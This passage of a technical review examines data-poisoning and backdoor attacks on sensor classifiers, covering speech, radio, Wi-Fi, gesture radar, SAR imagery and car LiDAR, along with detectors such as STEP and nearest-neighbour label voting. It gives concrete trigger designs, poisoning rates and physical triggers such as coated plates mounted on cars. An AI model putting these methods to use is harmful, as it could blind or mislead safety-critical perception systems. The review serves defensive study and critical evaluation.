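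If the trigger is a siren, a passing ambulance could expose the backdoor. Using a beep followed by a bark avoided this problem and raised the error rate to 81.9%. Either sound alone, or the two in reverse order, had little effect.

### The STEP detector

STEP, which Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, applies two tests to recordings as they reach a running model. It needs only the model's answers and some clean recordings for comparison.

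The first test mixes the recording with other people's speech. This normally changes the model's answer, so an unchanged answer suggests that a trigger is overriding everything else. The second test distorts the recording slightly, for example by adding noise or echo, changing its speed or removing high frequencies. Ordinary speech should still get the same answer, but a delicate trigger may stop working, which changes the answer. STEP compares the results of both tests with those for clean recordings and combines them into one score. It queries the model 26 times for each recording, in addition to the original query.

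AUROC and the equal error rate summarise the results. AUROC is the probability that a random recording with a trigger gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of triggered recordings STEP misses equals the share of clean recordings it wrongly flags.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | AUROC | Equal error rate |
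|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | 100% | 100% | 0.06% |
| Environmental sound | 100% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| Audible tone | 99.2% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| Emotional voice | 100% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| Room echo | 97.9% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
| Audio effects | 97.0% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| Raised pitch | 95.8% | 97.34% | 8.47% |

STEP averaged an AUROC of 97.92% and an equal error rate of 4.54%. It did worst on triggers that alter the speech itself. It detected room echoes almost entirely through the distortion test, which scored an AUROC of 94% alone, while the mixing test alone scored 58%, little better than guessing. The mixing test was more useful for added sounds such as the audible tone, on which it scored 99.8% alone and the distortion test scored 89.5%. In the loudspeaker tests, STEP detected every recording on which the attack had worked.

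These error rates would be a problem if attacks were rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 recordings contain a trigger. At the average equal error rate, STEP would catch about 95 of them and raise roughly 4,500 false alarms. Setting STEP to flag fewer recordings would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers.

The ultrasonic result is also doubtful. Both datasets contain recordings at 16,000 samples a second, which is too low a rate to represent an ultrasonic tone, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they added one. If they generated a 21 kHz tone directly at that rate, the result would be identical to a 5 kHz tone, which people can hear and should be as easy to detect as the other audible tone.

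Every attack in the main comparison poisoned 20% of the training recordings. The experiments did not cover transcription or an attacker who knows about STEP. Wang and colleagues argue that such an attacker would face a dilemma, because a trigger that withstands distortion has to be present throughout the recording, which tends to make it dominate when mixed with other speech.

A trigger that consists of the speaker's own voice may be an exception. The voice is present throughout, and noise and echo barely weakened the attack that used it, so the distortion test would probably miss it. Mixing in other voices might well hide the speaker's identity, and then the first test would miss it too. Nobody appears to have tried STEP on this trigger.

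Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, try to remove the trigger so that the system can still answer a legitimate user. They mute the parts of the spectrogram that the trigger occupies. This suits a tone at frequencies that speech does not use, but a trigger made from a room echo or a voice overlaps with the speech almost everywhere. They also train the muting program by comparing poisoned recordings with clean versions of the same recordings, which a real defender would rarely have.

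### Poisoning without a trigger

Aghakhani and colleagues made a speech recogniser mis-transcribe one chosen recording without adding anything to that recording. To turn a particular "eight" into "nine", they slightly altered short pieces of other recordings in which people say "nine". The alterations shift the model's internal representations of those pieces until they surround the representation of the target "eight". A model trained on the altered recordings then tends to classify the target as "nine". The attack is clean-label, meaning that the altered recordings keep their correct labels, and listeners still transcribed more than 85% of them correctly.

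The attack worked on 26 of 30 targets and altered only 0.17% of the training audio, about 25 seconds. But these changes were spread across an average of 388 recordings, or 4.5% of the files, so the attacker needed access to much more of the training data than was altered. In simulated rooms, up to 73% of the attacks still worked. Each attack affected only the recording it was designed for, so another person's "eight" would not normally be recognized as "nine".

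### Sounds other than speech

Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 studies in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* and concluded that poisoning of audio models remains underexplored and lacks standard benchmarks. Their survey covered voices, which get most of the attention. Dahme's study of vehicle sounds is a rare exception, and its trigger made no difference. Comparable experiments on machinery or sonar are hard to find.

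The speech results may not apply to other kinds of recordings. Resampling to 16,000 samples a second takes little computation and works as a defence for speech because most of the useful sound is below 8 kHz. But engineers detect some machine faults from ultrasonic sound, and many sonars transmit at ultrasonic frequencies, so resampling would remove the signal the model needs. Everyday sounds used as triggers would also have different effects. A siren is irrelevant to a transcription model, but volunteers label sirens in the New York street recordings, so a model trained on those recordings has to learn to recognise sirens.

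STEP's tests would need redesigning too. Speeding up a recording of speech slightly leaves the words the same, but speeding up a recording of a motor raises its pitch, which may be what distinguishes a healthy motor from a faulty one. Mixing a truck recording with a car recording produces a plausible street scene with two vehicles, so a change in the model's answer would be weak evidence of a trigger.

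Fixed microphones might even make the echo attack easier. Each one records echoes from the same walls and road surface every time, so if most truck recordings came from one street, a model could learn that street's echo as a sign of trucks without any attacker. Testing on a different street, as the Ilmenau researchers did, is a good way to check for this.

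## Poisoned radio and radar data

A radio receiver records whatever signals reach its antenna, and most of them come from other people's transmitters. An outsider can add data to a radio dataset by transmitting while someone is recording it. A radar records echoes of its own signal, so an outsider has to either imitate an echo, which takes electronics that copy the radar's waveform, or change one, which can be done with a piece of sheet metal.

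Labels for radio and radar data are hard to check because a plotted radio signal looks much like noise and a radar map shows only a few bright patches. To check them, a reviewer usually needs a second record of what happened, such as the transmitter's log or a video.

### Modulation classifiers

A transmitter sends data by varying the strength, phase or frequency of a radio wave. The pattern of variation is called its modulation scheme. One common scheme uses four phases, a quarter of a cycle apart, so each transmitted phase carries two bits. A modulation classifier identifies a transmitter's scheme from the received signal alone.

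The classifier's input is a series of I/Q samples. The receiver stores each sample as two numbers, I and Q. I measures the part of the wave that is in step with a reference wave, and Q measures the part that is a quarter of a cycle out of step. The amplitude is √(I² + Q²), and the phase is the angle of the point (I, Q). The samples (1, 1) and (−1, 1) therefore have the same amplitude but differ in phase by 90 degrees.

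The phase also depends on the distance to the transmitter, which the receiver doesn't usually know, so rotating every sample by the same angle produces a signal that looks ordinary. In 2019, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu shifted the phase of some training signals and relabelled them. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) describes this as the first backdoor attack on radio communications. A developer can counter a phase-shift trigger by training on randomly rotated copies of the signals, so that rotation no longer helps to predict the label.

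Other published attacks add faint noise at random positions or a pair of fixed random patterns, and clean-label versions also exist. All of them edit the dataset after the receiver has recorded it.

### A trigger made by an amplifier

Salmi and Bogucka wanted a trigger that would already be in the signal when the receiver recorded it. They simulated a transmitter that sends data on 128 narrow frequencies at once. The 128 waves occasionally add up to a high peak. A power amplifier can't reproduce peaks above a certain limit, so it flattens them, which is called clipping.

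The attacker slightly raises the amplitude of samples that are already within a tenth of the limit, so the amplifier clips them too. If the limit is 1, a sample of 0.94 is raised to just over 1 and then clipped to 1. Ordinary signals also contain clipped peaks, so the extra distortion looks natural. It survived the simulated receiver's program for removing clipping distortion.

The simulated dataset had 10,000 symbols (blocks of 160 samples) in 11 modulation schemes. Poisoning 5% of the symbols gave an attack success rate of about 95%. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's attack had to poison 12% for the same result, and the attack that uses fixed random patterns had to poison 15%. The share of altered samples is much smaller than these percentages of symbols, because only some samples in each poisoned symbol are near the clipping limit. Accuracy on clean signals stayed within about two percentage points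 of a clean model's.

These results come entirely from simulation. To activate the backdoor, the attacker transmits the distortion at the same time as someone else's signal, and the simulation adds the two together. On a real channel, the two transmissions would have to align almost sample for sample at the receiver.

Salmi and Bogucka report success rates above 92% even at a signal-to-noise ratio of −8 decibels, where the noise has about six times the power of the signal. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own formulas, in which the trigger changes a sample by at most about a tenth of the clipping limit. The noise would typically be more than ten times larger than that change, so a classifier should hardly be able to distinguish triggered signals from clean ones and should treat them alike. The simulated trigger may have been stronger than the formulas imply, or the clean model may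 have been so inaccurate in heavy noise that the poisoned one could give the attacker's answer nearly every time without losing much accuracy. Counting how often the poisoned model gives that answer for clean signals would help show which explanation is right.

Salmi and Bogucka call the attack physical, but it also changes labels. They argue that an intruder would struggle to reach a finished dataset in a well-defended system, so they create the trigger before the dataset exists. However, someone must then relabel the affected samples as the attacker's chosen scheme, which requires access to the dataset.

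A partner organisation might be able to do both if it transmitted the signals for a dataset and supplied the record of which scheme it used. Even then, the attack would need a dataset that labels every sample separately, as the simulated one does, and many datasets have only one label for a whole recording. A clean-label version, in which the attacker distorts only signals that already use the target scheme, would avoid this problem, but Salmi and Bogucka did not test one.

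Three detectors tested on the poisoned model all failed. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, gave all 11 schemes scores between 0.92 and 1.13, and only a score above 2 raises an alarm. STRIP, which checks whether a model's answers stay the same when disturbances are added to its input, found almost no difference between clean and triggered signals. Activation clustering, which looks for separate groups in the model's internal values, scored about 0.07, far below the 0.4 that would suggest two groups.

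### Spectrum sensing and Wi-Fi

Spectrum sensing, in which a transmitter checks whether a channel is free, provides a clearer example of poisoning by transmission alone. In the simulation by Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek described earlier, the attacker poisoned the retraining data by transmitting short bursts, without modifying any files.

That attack depended on labels that came from the channel's true state. If the system instead labelled each time slot by measuring the channel again later in the same slot, a burst confined to the first measurement would still produce a false example, with a strong signal and the label "idle". A transmission that lasted for the whole slot would not, because the channel would be busy and the label would be right. Whether an outsider can poison a radio dataset by transmitting can therefore depend on when and how the system assigns the label.

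Wi-Fi sensing detects people's movements from ordinary Wi-Fi signals. Each Wi-Fi packet starts with a known signal X. The room changes this signal by a factor H, so the receiver picks up Y = HX and can calculate H = Y/X for each frequency. A moving hand changes H, and a classifier learns which changes go with which gesture.

An outsider who transmits a signal J during the known part of the packet changes the receiver's calculation to (HX + J)/X = H + J/X. The J/X term is false data that the attacker controls through J. In principle, the same interference could fool a running classifier or contaminate a training set. To insert a particular pattern into the data, though, the attacker would need to time the transmission to a small part of each packet and know how their own signal changes on its way to the receiver.

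Han and colleagues cite attacks in which small changes to these measurements fool a running gesture classifier, and they list label flipping during training as a separate threat. Singha and colleagues expect their label-flipping results to extend to Wi-Fi, but their experiments used millimetre-wave radar, which works at much higher frequencies and gives a sharper picture of a moving hand.

### From a chirp to a gesture

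The radar in those experiments, like a car's radar, sends a signal that rises in frequency, called a chirp. It measures distance from the difference in frequency between each echo and the chirp it is still sending. Mixing the echo with the chirp produces a tone at that difference. If the chirp rises by 50 megahertz every microsecond, a hand 80 centimetres away produces a tone of about 267 kilohertz, and a hand a metre away one of about 333 kilohertz. A Fourier transform separates the tones, which gives the distance to every object that reflects the signal.

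A second Fourier transform, across many chirps, gives the speed. A hand approaching at one metre per second moves a tenth of a millimetre between chirps sent 100 microseconds apart, which shortens the round trip by 0.2 millimetres. The tone hardly changes, but at a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres the phase of the echo shifts by about 18 degrees, which is easy to measure over many chirps. Distance and speed together form a range-Doppler map.

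A third transform compares the signals received by the different antennas. An echo from one side reaches the nearest antenna first, so its phase differs slightly from one antenna to the next, and the software calculates the direction from that difference. After filtering out clutter, the software produces a range-angle map, in which a hand appears as a bright patch. A gesture is represented as a short sequence of these maps.

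In a push, the patch moves towards the radar, and in a pull it moves away, but any single frame could belong to either. To check the labels, a reviewer would have to follow the patch through the whole of each sequence, for thousands of sequences. A program could do some of this work by flagging every sequence labelled "push" in which the hand first moves away from the radar, but Singha and colleagues did not try this.

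### False labels on radar gestures

The dataset contains 1,775 recordings of each of six gestures, 10,650 in total: push, pull, slide left, slide right, clockwise turn and anticlockwise turn. The training set was 6,300 recordings from a bedroom, a laboratory and two offices, and the test set was 2,250 from a living room, so the model could not succeed by memorising the training rooms. Without any attack, an ordinary classifier scored 96.43%.

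They also trained a second classifier by contrastive learning. This method first trains a network to give similar internal values to recordings with the same label and different values to recordings with different labels. It then adds a layer that names the gesture. The second classifier scored 97.92%.

The attacker in this study changes labels in one of three ways. In a random attack, the attacker picks recordings from the whole training set and gives them any other label. An inner-trajectory attack swaps labels between gestures that follow the same path in opposite directions, such as push and pull. A cross-trajectory attack swaps labels between gestures with different paths, such as push and slide left.

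Random flips did the most damage. With 20% of the labels flipped, both classifiers fell to around 70% accuracy. For the contrastive classifier, inner-trajectory flips were the second most damaging and cross-trajectory flips the third. However, cross-trajectory flips in both directions made both classifiers nearly unusable once more than 30% of the labels were false. It is unclear from the paper whether the rates for inner-trajectory and cross-trajectory flips are shares of all labels or only of the labels in the chosen classes.

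The contrastive classifier was better on clean data but lost accuracy faster under attack. A likely reason is that it learns from pairs, and a pair is reliable only if both labels are right. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, both labels are right in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs that share a label.

An operator who saw accuracy drop to 70% could not conclude that someone had poisoned the data. The unpoisoned classifiers were only 59.83% and 67.75% accurate when ten people performed the gestures 45 or 60 degrees off to the side of the radar, angles missing from the training data.

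### Nearest neighbours as a defence

Singha and colleagues' defence does not need a set of labels known to be correct. It first trains the network without any labels, so that recordings of similar movements produce similar internal values. For each recording, it then finds the 250 most similar ones and takes a vote among their labels. If the result matches the recording's own label, the defence treats the recording as trustworthy. It uses these trustworthy recordings to find reliable pairs, trains the network on those pairs, and finally trains a classifier on the trustworthy recordings.

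| Training labels | Ordinary classifier | Contrastive classifier | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 96.43% | 97.92% | 98.78% |
| 20% flipped at random | about 70% | about 70% | almost unchanged |
| 80% flipped at random | near guessing | near guessing | above 90% |

The defence also kept accuracy above 90% when the attacker flipped 40% of the labels by either of the other two methods. It slightly improved results on clean data, which Singha and colleagues attribute to its filtering out poor recordings.

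The classifier can still learn when four labels in five are false because the false labels are split among several gestures. Suppose all 250 neighbours of a push are also pushes. If the attacker has flipped 80% of the labels at random, about 50 neighbours still have the label "push", and the other 200 are spread over five gestures, or about 40 each, so "push" narrowly wins the vote. With six gestures, the true label remains the most common until the attacker has flipped five sixths of the labels.

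An attacker who always turns "push" into "pull" needs far fewer flips to win the vote than one who flips labels at random. With 40% of the labels flipped, the vote is about 150 to 100 for "push". Above 50%, "pull" wins, and the defence would accept the false labels and reject the true ones. This fits the finding that random flips did the most harm to the undefended classifiers but the least harm to the defended one.

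In a dataset with rare classes, the vote could reject correct labels even without an attack. Each gesture had roughly 1,050 training recordings, so all 250 neighbours could come from the same gesture. The Melbourne traffic sounds that Dahme used had only about 182 trucks in the training set. Even if the network separated trucks perfectly, at least 69 of a truck's 250 nearest neighbours would be other vehicles. Many trucks sound like cars, so the real number would probably be much higher, and the vote could reject correct truck labels. Using fewer neighbours would reduce that risk but make the vote easier to sway.

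### A metal plate as a trigger

Several of the same researchers later tried to plant a backdoor in a gesture classifier. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025) used a square of aluminium sheet, 5 or 10 centimetres wide, as the trigger. They wanted the classifier to label a push as a pull when the person making it wore the sheet.

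Their attacker is one of several people who contribute recordings to a dataset, and so can supply false labels without breaking into anything. Each gesture in the dataset consists of 32 range-angle maps. The attacker replaces some of these with maps recorded while wearing the plate, then labels the whole gesture "pull". The attacker simulates the radar to help choose where on the body to wear the plate, and analyzes a similar classifier to find which maps most influence its output.

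The researchers recorded 8,640 gestures by three people in a hallway, and a clean classifier scored 99.42% on them. They then carried out the attack in a classroom. With eight frames replaced in each poisoned recording and an "injection rate" of 0.4, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on average, and 82% of the time when the plate was under clothing, which radar passes through easily.

| Placement and frames | Attack success rate |
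|---|---|
| Chosen placement, chosen frames | 84% |
| Plate elsewhere, such as on the leg | 66% |
| First eight frames | 57% |
| Neither chosen | 48% |

Making the classifier label a push as a different kind of movement was harder. The attack made it report a right swipe somewhat over 60% of the time and an anticlockwise turn somewhat over 70%.

Bi and colleagues do not define the injection rate. It can hardly be a share of the whole training set, because pushes made up only a sixth of it. If it is a share of the push recordings, the attacker poisoned about 460 gestures, or 7% of the training set. That share would be high for one contributor to a large dataset but is quite possible in a small one.

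The backdoor also reduced accuracy on clean gestures from 99.42% to about 95% when the target was a push and to about 90% when it was a left swipe. Bi and colleagues consider this stealthy, but a developer with an earlier version of the model would probably notice the drop. The poisoned recordings are also physically odd, because the plate is present in only 8 of the 32 frames and so appears and vanishes during a single gesture. A program that compared neighbouring frames might detect the change.

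There is also some doubt about whether the classifier learned to associate "pull" with the plate alone, or partly with the person or room in the poisoned frames. For each gesture and position, the team recorded nine performances with the plate, using one as a source of poisoned frames and eight as tests. The poisoned frames therefore appear to show the same person in the same classroom as the tests, while the clean training recordings show other sessions in a hallway. The clutter filter should remove most of the room, but not the person. The large and small plates worked about equally well, which is compatible with either explanation. The researchers could check this by having the same person repeat the gestures in the classroom without the plate.

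Bi and colleagues also report that the attack always worked at seven angles, some of which were absent from the training data. But they used the best of their trained models for that test, so the result isn't comparable with the 84%, which is an average over 30 training runs. They suggest two defences, a program that detects metal plates and extra training examples that show the plate with the correct label, but tested neither. The nearest-neighbour vote might not help much, because poisoned gestures that contain the same plate may be one another's neighbours and vote for the same false label.

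### Radar images of vehicles and ships

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) images the ground from an aircraft or satellite, at night and through cloud. It sends many pulses as it flies and combines their echoes, which gives it the sharpness of a much longer antenna. Military analysts use classifiers to identify vehicles in SAR images, where a tank is often little more than a cluster of bright dots beside a dark shadow.

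SAR images also contain speckle, a grainy pattern that forms when echoes from many small surfaces reinforce or cancel one another. Speckle multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a random factor, so bright areas vary more than dark ones. In the usual model, the spread of a pixel's brightness is its average divided by √L, where L is the number of independent looks that the software averages. With three looks, brightness typically varies by 58% of its average, which makes a faint trigger easy to hide.

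*Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in federated learning, where several organisations train one model together without sharing their images. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the weight changes to a central server, which combines them. The server never receives the images, so it can't inspect them for poison.

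They divided MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten types of military vehicle, among ten simulated organisations. The training set has 2,814 images. Malicious organisations added a bright three-by-three-pixel trigger to some of their images and changed those images' labels. They spread the trigger over the coarse, slowly varying part of each image, which holds most of a SAR image's energy. The table gives the attack success rate for different shares of images poisoned by each malicious organisation.

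| How the server combines changes | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 88.5% | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| Median | 36.8% | 49.1% | 57.8% |
| Lockdown, an earlier defence | 10.7% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Hou and colleagues' defence | 3.2% | 5.7% | 8.9% |

These poisoning rates are much lower as shares of the whole dataset. If one organisation in ten were malicious and the images were evenly divided, poisoning 10% of its images would alter about 28 of the 2,814. However, these attackers are more powerful than someone who can only edit files, because they also control their own part of the training.

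In this defence, the server looks for patterns in the weight changes that differ sharply between organisations. It then creates training images with realistic speckle and sends them to every organisation, so that the model learns to ignore small disturbances. It also gives less weight to organisations whose weight changes vary widely from one round to the next.

The results may overstate how well the defence works, because the formula for the extra training images includes the attacker's trigger pattern, which a real defender would not have. The reported figures also don't quite match. With 30% of the malicious organisations' images poisoned, the success rate is 8.9% in the main results but less than 3% in the experiments used to tune the defence.

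Zeng, Wei and colleagues (*CMo-IABA*, 2026) poisoned SAR classifiers without federated learning. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to search for triggers that are effective and hard to see. They report better results than five existing attacks in tests on six kinds of neural network, using MSTAR and a set of ship images.

Both teams added their triggers to finished images. In principle, an attacker could create a bright spot from the ground with a corner reflector, a metal shape that sends radar waves straight back. Researchers who attack deployed SAR classifiers often propose using corner reflectors. But according to *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulates such an attack, nobody had physically demonstrated any attack on a SAR system. A reflector's brightness also depends on the viewing direction, so a spot that appears on one pass of the aircraft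 may be fainter or absent on the next.

### Automotive radar

No published experiment appears to have poisoned the training data of a car's radar. Research on attacks against automotive radar has concentrated on running systems. For example, *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers* (Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik, 2025) describes an attack on a classifier that identifies objects from radar points collected over several frames. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. It mentions poisoning as one type of attack, but it classifies the studies by stages that run from the sensor's input to the combination of several sensors, with no stage for training.

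The gesture results are a poor guide to what would happen in a car. A gesture classifier assigns one of six classes to radar data from one person a metre or two away. A car's radar detects dozens of objects at once, many of them metal, so a small aluminium plate would hardly stand out.

The car's other sensors might also limit the damage. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine camera images with radar on altered nuScenes recordings. Altering the camera images badly reduced performance, while altering the radar data had a smaller effect, especially on object detection. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' heavy reliance on camera images and to the way the models filter radar points.

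A model that makes little use of its radar data might also be unaffected by a trigger in that data. But these attacks targeted finished models, and poisoned training could change how much a model relies on each sensor. If a radar pattern predicted the label better than the camera image did, training would make the model rely more on that pattern, just as the traffic-light classifier came to rely more on the animals on the billboards and less on the lamps.

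Attackers could also target the labels, as they can when a camera labels LiDAR scans. Models that estimate distance from camera and radar data typically learn from LiDAR measurements, so altering those measurements would poison the labels. Researchers could test this with existing datasets by shifting some of the LiDAR distances, retraining one of the five models and measuring its errors on unaltered recordings.

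## Poisoned LiDAR point clouds

A car's LiDAR model learns to find and name objects from boxes that annotators draw around clusters of points. An attacker can therefore alter the points, the boxes or both. Most published attacks alter both.

### From points to boxes

One sweep of an automotive LiDAR contains roughly 100,000 points, each with a position and an intensity. A detector turns these points into boxes, each with a position, size, direction, class and confidence score.

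The detector first groups the points. VoxelNet and SECOND, two common detectors, sort them into voxels, the small boxes described earlier. PointPillars sorts them into vertical columns, and 3DSSD works on individual points. A neural network then detects patterns in each group and its surroundings, proposes boxes, and drops those with low confidence. During training, the program adjusts the network until its boxes match the annotators'.

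Distance makes all of this harder because the laser beams spread apart. Suppose a LiDAR fires pulses 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. At 10 metres, the pulses land about 3.5 centimetres apart horizontally and 7 centimetres apart vertically, so a plate measuring 20 by 30 centimetres returns about 25 points. The same plate returns about 6 points at 20 metres and 3 at 30 metres.

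An attacker who adds a trigger by editing a point cloud file can give it any number of points at any distance, with any intensity. A real object returns fewer points as it gets farther away, the intensity of those points depends on its surface and angle, and it blocks the laser from reaching whatever is behind it. A detector that has learned the trigger from edited files may therefore not recognise a physical version of it.

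### Roof objects and camera patches

The first backdoor in a LiDAR detector avoided this problem by using a very large trigger. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who contributes labelled scans to a dataset, as the owner of a self-driving car might. The attacker adds the points of a ball or a cargo bag to the roofs of some cars and deletes those cars' bounding boxes from the labels, so the detector learns to ignore any car carrying such an object.

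With 14% of the training scans poisoned, a ball 80 centimetres across hid 92% of cars from the detector in edited KITTI scans, and a ball half as wide hid 71%. The researchers then drove a LiDAR towards a real sedan, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. The detector missed the sedan in 96% of 187 scans with a cargo bag on its roof, and in 97% of 130 scans with an exercise ball. The researchers did not report how often an unpoisoned detector missed the same car with the same load, so the bag and ball may have caused some of these failures without the poisoning.

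An obvious car without a box looks suspicious, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that leaves every real car's box in place. It adds clusters of points that look like cars to the detector but not to people, and attaches the trigger to those clusters. Fifty volunteers looked for vehicles in the altered scans and recognised a fake one in only 13.5% of their observations. This version worked on 75% of cars in edited scans and 94% of the time on the road with the bag. Later papers class the whole attack as label editing, but an honest annotator would also leave these clusters without boxes, so this version might not need false labels.

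*BadLiDet* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023) uses small changes to the raw points instead of the large object. Parsons and Li describe the attack as highly successful against several detectors, but the attacker also edits the labels.

*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) put the trigger in the camera image and left the LiDAR data unchanged. Many driving systems combine the two sensors by projecting each LiDAR point onto the image and attaching the image features at that spot. Most pixels have no LiDAR point, so this step discards most of a camera trigger. Typically only 25 to 35 of the 225 pixels in one square trigger remained, and they varied from frame to frame.

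This accidental protection can be strong. Three older camera attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time against Focals Conv-F, one of the models that combine camera and LiDAR data. BadFusion succeeded 90.5% of the time by placing a single-colour patch, which looks the same whichever pixels remain, where LiDAR points are dense. But another model, EPNet, blends image features from around each point, and two of the older attacks worked on it more than 90% of the time. Adding a second sensor therefore did not guarantee protection, which evidently came from a particular way of combining the data. BadFusion poisoned 15% of the training frames, edited their labels, and was entirely digital.

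### MOBA and reflective surfaces

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small trigger that would work on real roads as well as in digital data. They argued that earlier digital triggers had failed on roads because their designers ignored how materials reflect laser light.

Smooth metal reflects like a mirror, so it looks bright when it faces the LiDAR and dim when turned away. A rough white surface scatters light in all directions, so some light returns from almost any angle. The researchers gave each material a score of 0.2 × (mirror-like reflectance) + 0.8 × (scattered reflectance), averaged over many angles. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment, scored highest, at 0.26. Aluminium scored 0.21, copper 0.20 and paper 0.17.

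They then had to choose an intensity for the trigger's points in the training files. The correct value depends on the angle of the laser, which the attacker can't know in advance, so they averaged a standard formula for rough surfaces over the possible angles:

R ≈ (ρ/π) × (A + 4B/3π)

Here ρ is the share of light that the surface scatters, and A and B depend on its roughness. They also made the numbers of points across and down the trigger each proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance, so a trigger twice as far away has a quarter as many points, subject to a set minimum.

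MOBA's attacker must be able to edit the labels in a public dataset release, for example by publishing an altered copy of a benchmark. In the main experiment, Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15% of KITTI's 3,712 training scans, or about 557, and shrank the labelled boxes around cars with the trigger. For the test, they attached a real coated plate to a car and recorded about 500 pairs of LiDAR scans and camera images at various distances and angles. The table shows how often each attack made the detector draw a box that was too small.

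| Detector | MOBA | BadLiDet | Roof-object attack | BadFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 93.9% | 49.7% | 43.3% | – |
| SECOND | 94.0% | 40.2% | 34.3% | – |
| PointPillars | 90.2% | 46.2% | 39.5% | – |
| MVX-Net (LiDAR and camera) | 95.9% | – | – | 63.3% |

MOBA's headline figure of 93.5% is the average of its four results. The comparison with older attacks is less informative, because the researchers re-ran those attacks with MOBA's small plate. The roof-object attack did badly with that plate, but it had worked 96% of the time in road tests with its own cargo bag.

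The percentages also suggest that the test was much smaller than 500 scans. The paper reports success rates of 91.67%, 88.88% and 96.42% from three viewing directions, without naming the detector. These rates match 11 out of 12, 8 out of 9 and 27 out of 28. Together, that makes 46 out of 49, or 93.9%, which is the same as the VoxelNet result in the table.

The attack on MVX-Net succeeded in 95.9% of 49 cases when the intensities of the trigger's points came from the reflectance formula, and in 91.8% when they were random. That is a difference of two cases, which is too small to mean much. Thinning the trigger with distance had a clearer effect, since success fell to 79.6% without it.

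The road test supports the choice of titanium dioxide but not the scores used to choose it. Copper plates worked 78% of the time, paper plates about half the time and aluminium plates only 37%, although aluminium had scored second and paper last. Paper's success also suggests that the detector learned something about the plate's shape as well as its brightness.

MOBA needs many poisoned scans to reach these figures. With 5% of the training scans poisoned (about 186), it succeeded 70% of the time on VoxelNet and 65% on MVX-Net.

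### Mirage and correct labels

In June 2026, Parsons and Li described a clean-label attack that needs no access to the victim's model or training program. The attacker adds a dense cluster of points to a few cars, whose bounding boxes keep their correct "car" labels. The detector learns to associate the cluster with cars, so it should later mistake a pedestrian or cyclist with the same cluster for a car.

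To design the cluster, the researchers trained 3DSSD as a substitute for the victim's detector, first on nuScenes and then on cars from KITTI. They repeatedly moved the cluster's 250 points until the substitute reported a car wherever the cluster was, though the resulting shape looks nothing like a car. In a separate comparison at a higher poisoning rate, a ball-shaped cluster caused 61% of pedestrians and cyclists to be detected as cars, compared with 26% for a car-shaped cluster.

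The victim model, PointPillars, was trained on 3,260 KITTI frames, so the 0.5% poisoning rate is 16 frames, each with the cluster on one car. A LiDAR running at ten sweeps a second records 16 frames in less than two seconds.

Two features of the experiment helped the attacker. The detector had already been fully trained on clean data, and the researchers then trained it on the poisoned set for the equivalent of 40 more passes. This resembles updating an existing detector, but it does not show that 16 frames would be enough to poison one trained from scratch. The attacker also knew some of the victim's data, since the 16 poisoned frames were among the 600 used to design the cluster.

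The researchers tested the backdoor on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. For comparison, they trained another detector on frames poisoned with a ball of randomly placed points and tested it with the same ball.

| Detector | Trigger | Reported as a car | Missed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Random ball | 42% | 58% |
| PointPillars | Mirage | 73% | 26% |
| SECOND | Random ball | 56.5% | 27.5% |
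| SECOND | Mirage | 47.5% | 27% |

Mirage made PointPillars detect 83% of cyclists and 63% of pedestrians as cars. The results on SECOND are weaker than they look, because that test used a larger cluster, poisoned 10% of the frames (326), and counted false cars up to 5 metres from the trigger instead of 3. Even with these changes, the random ball did better than Mirage on SECOND.

All of these figures include cars detected with a confidence of only 0.1. When Parsons and Li required a confidence of 0.5, Mirage's rate on SECOND fell to 25.5% and the random ball's to 8%. Mirage's careful design therefore produced more high-confidence false cars on SECOND than the random ball did, but fewer false cars overall.

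The larger problem is that the paper reports no test of an unpoisoned detector on the same scenes. The trigger is a cluster about two metres wide that contains 1,000 points, four copies of each of the original 250. It could easily obscure a pedestrian who returns fewer than 100 points. The researchers also designed it to make an unpoisoned substitute detector report a car, so it might fool an unpoisoned PointPillars too. In that case, part of the 73% would be due to evasion rather than poisoning.

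Success peaked at 83% with 391 poisoned frames (12% of the total), only ten points higher than with 16. The small difference could mean that the trigger would often succeed without poisoning, or that the detector learned the backdoor from very few examples. Running the original PointPillars on the 200 test scenes would show how much the poisoning added.

The poisoned detector's average precision on clean scenes, a score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, also fell from 63.6 to 57.5. On SECOND, it fell by 5.3 points. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to the additional training, since the random ball caused a slightly larger one. The drop was also broadly similar at every poisoning rate they tried, including 0.1%, or three frames. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the additional training on clean data. A developer who compared the two versions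 would probably notice the drop and might not release the update.

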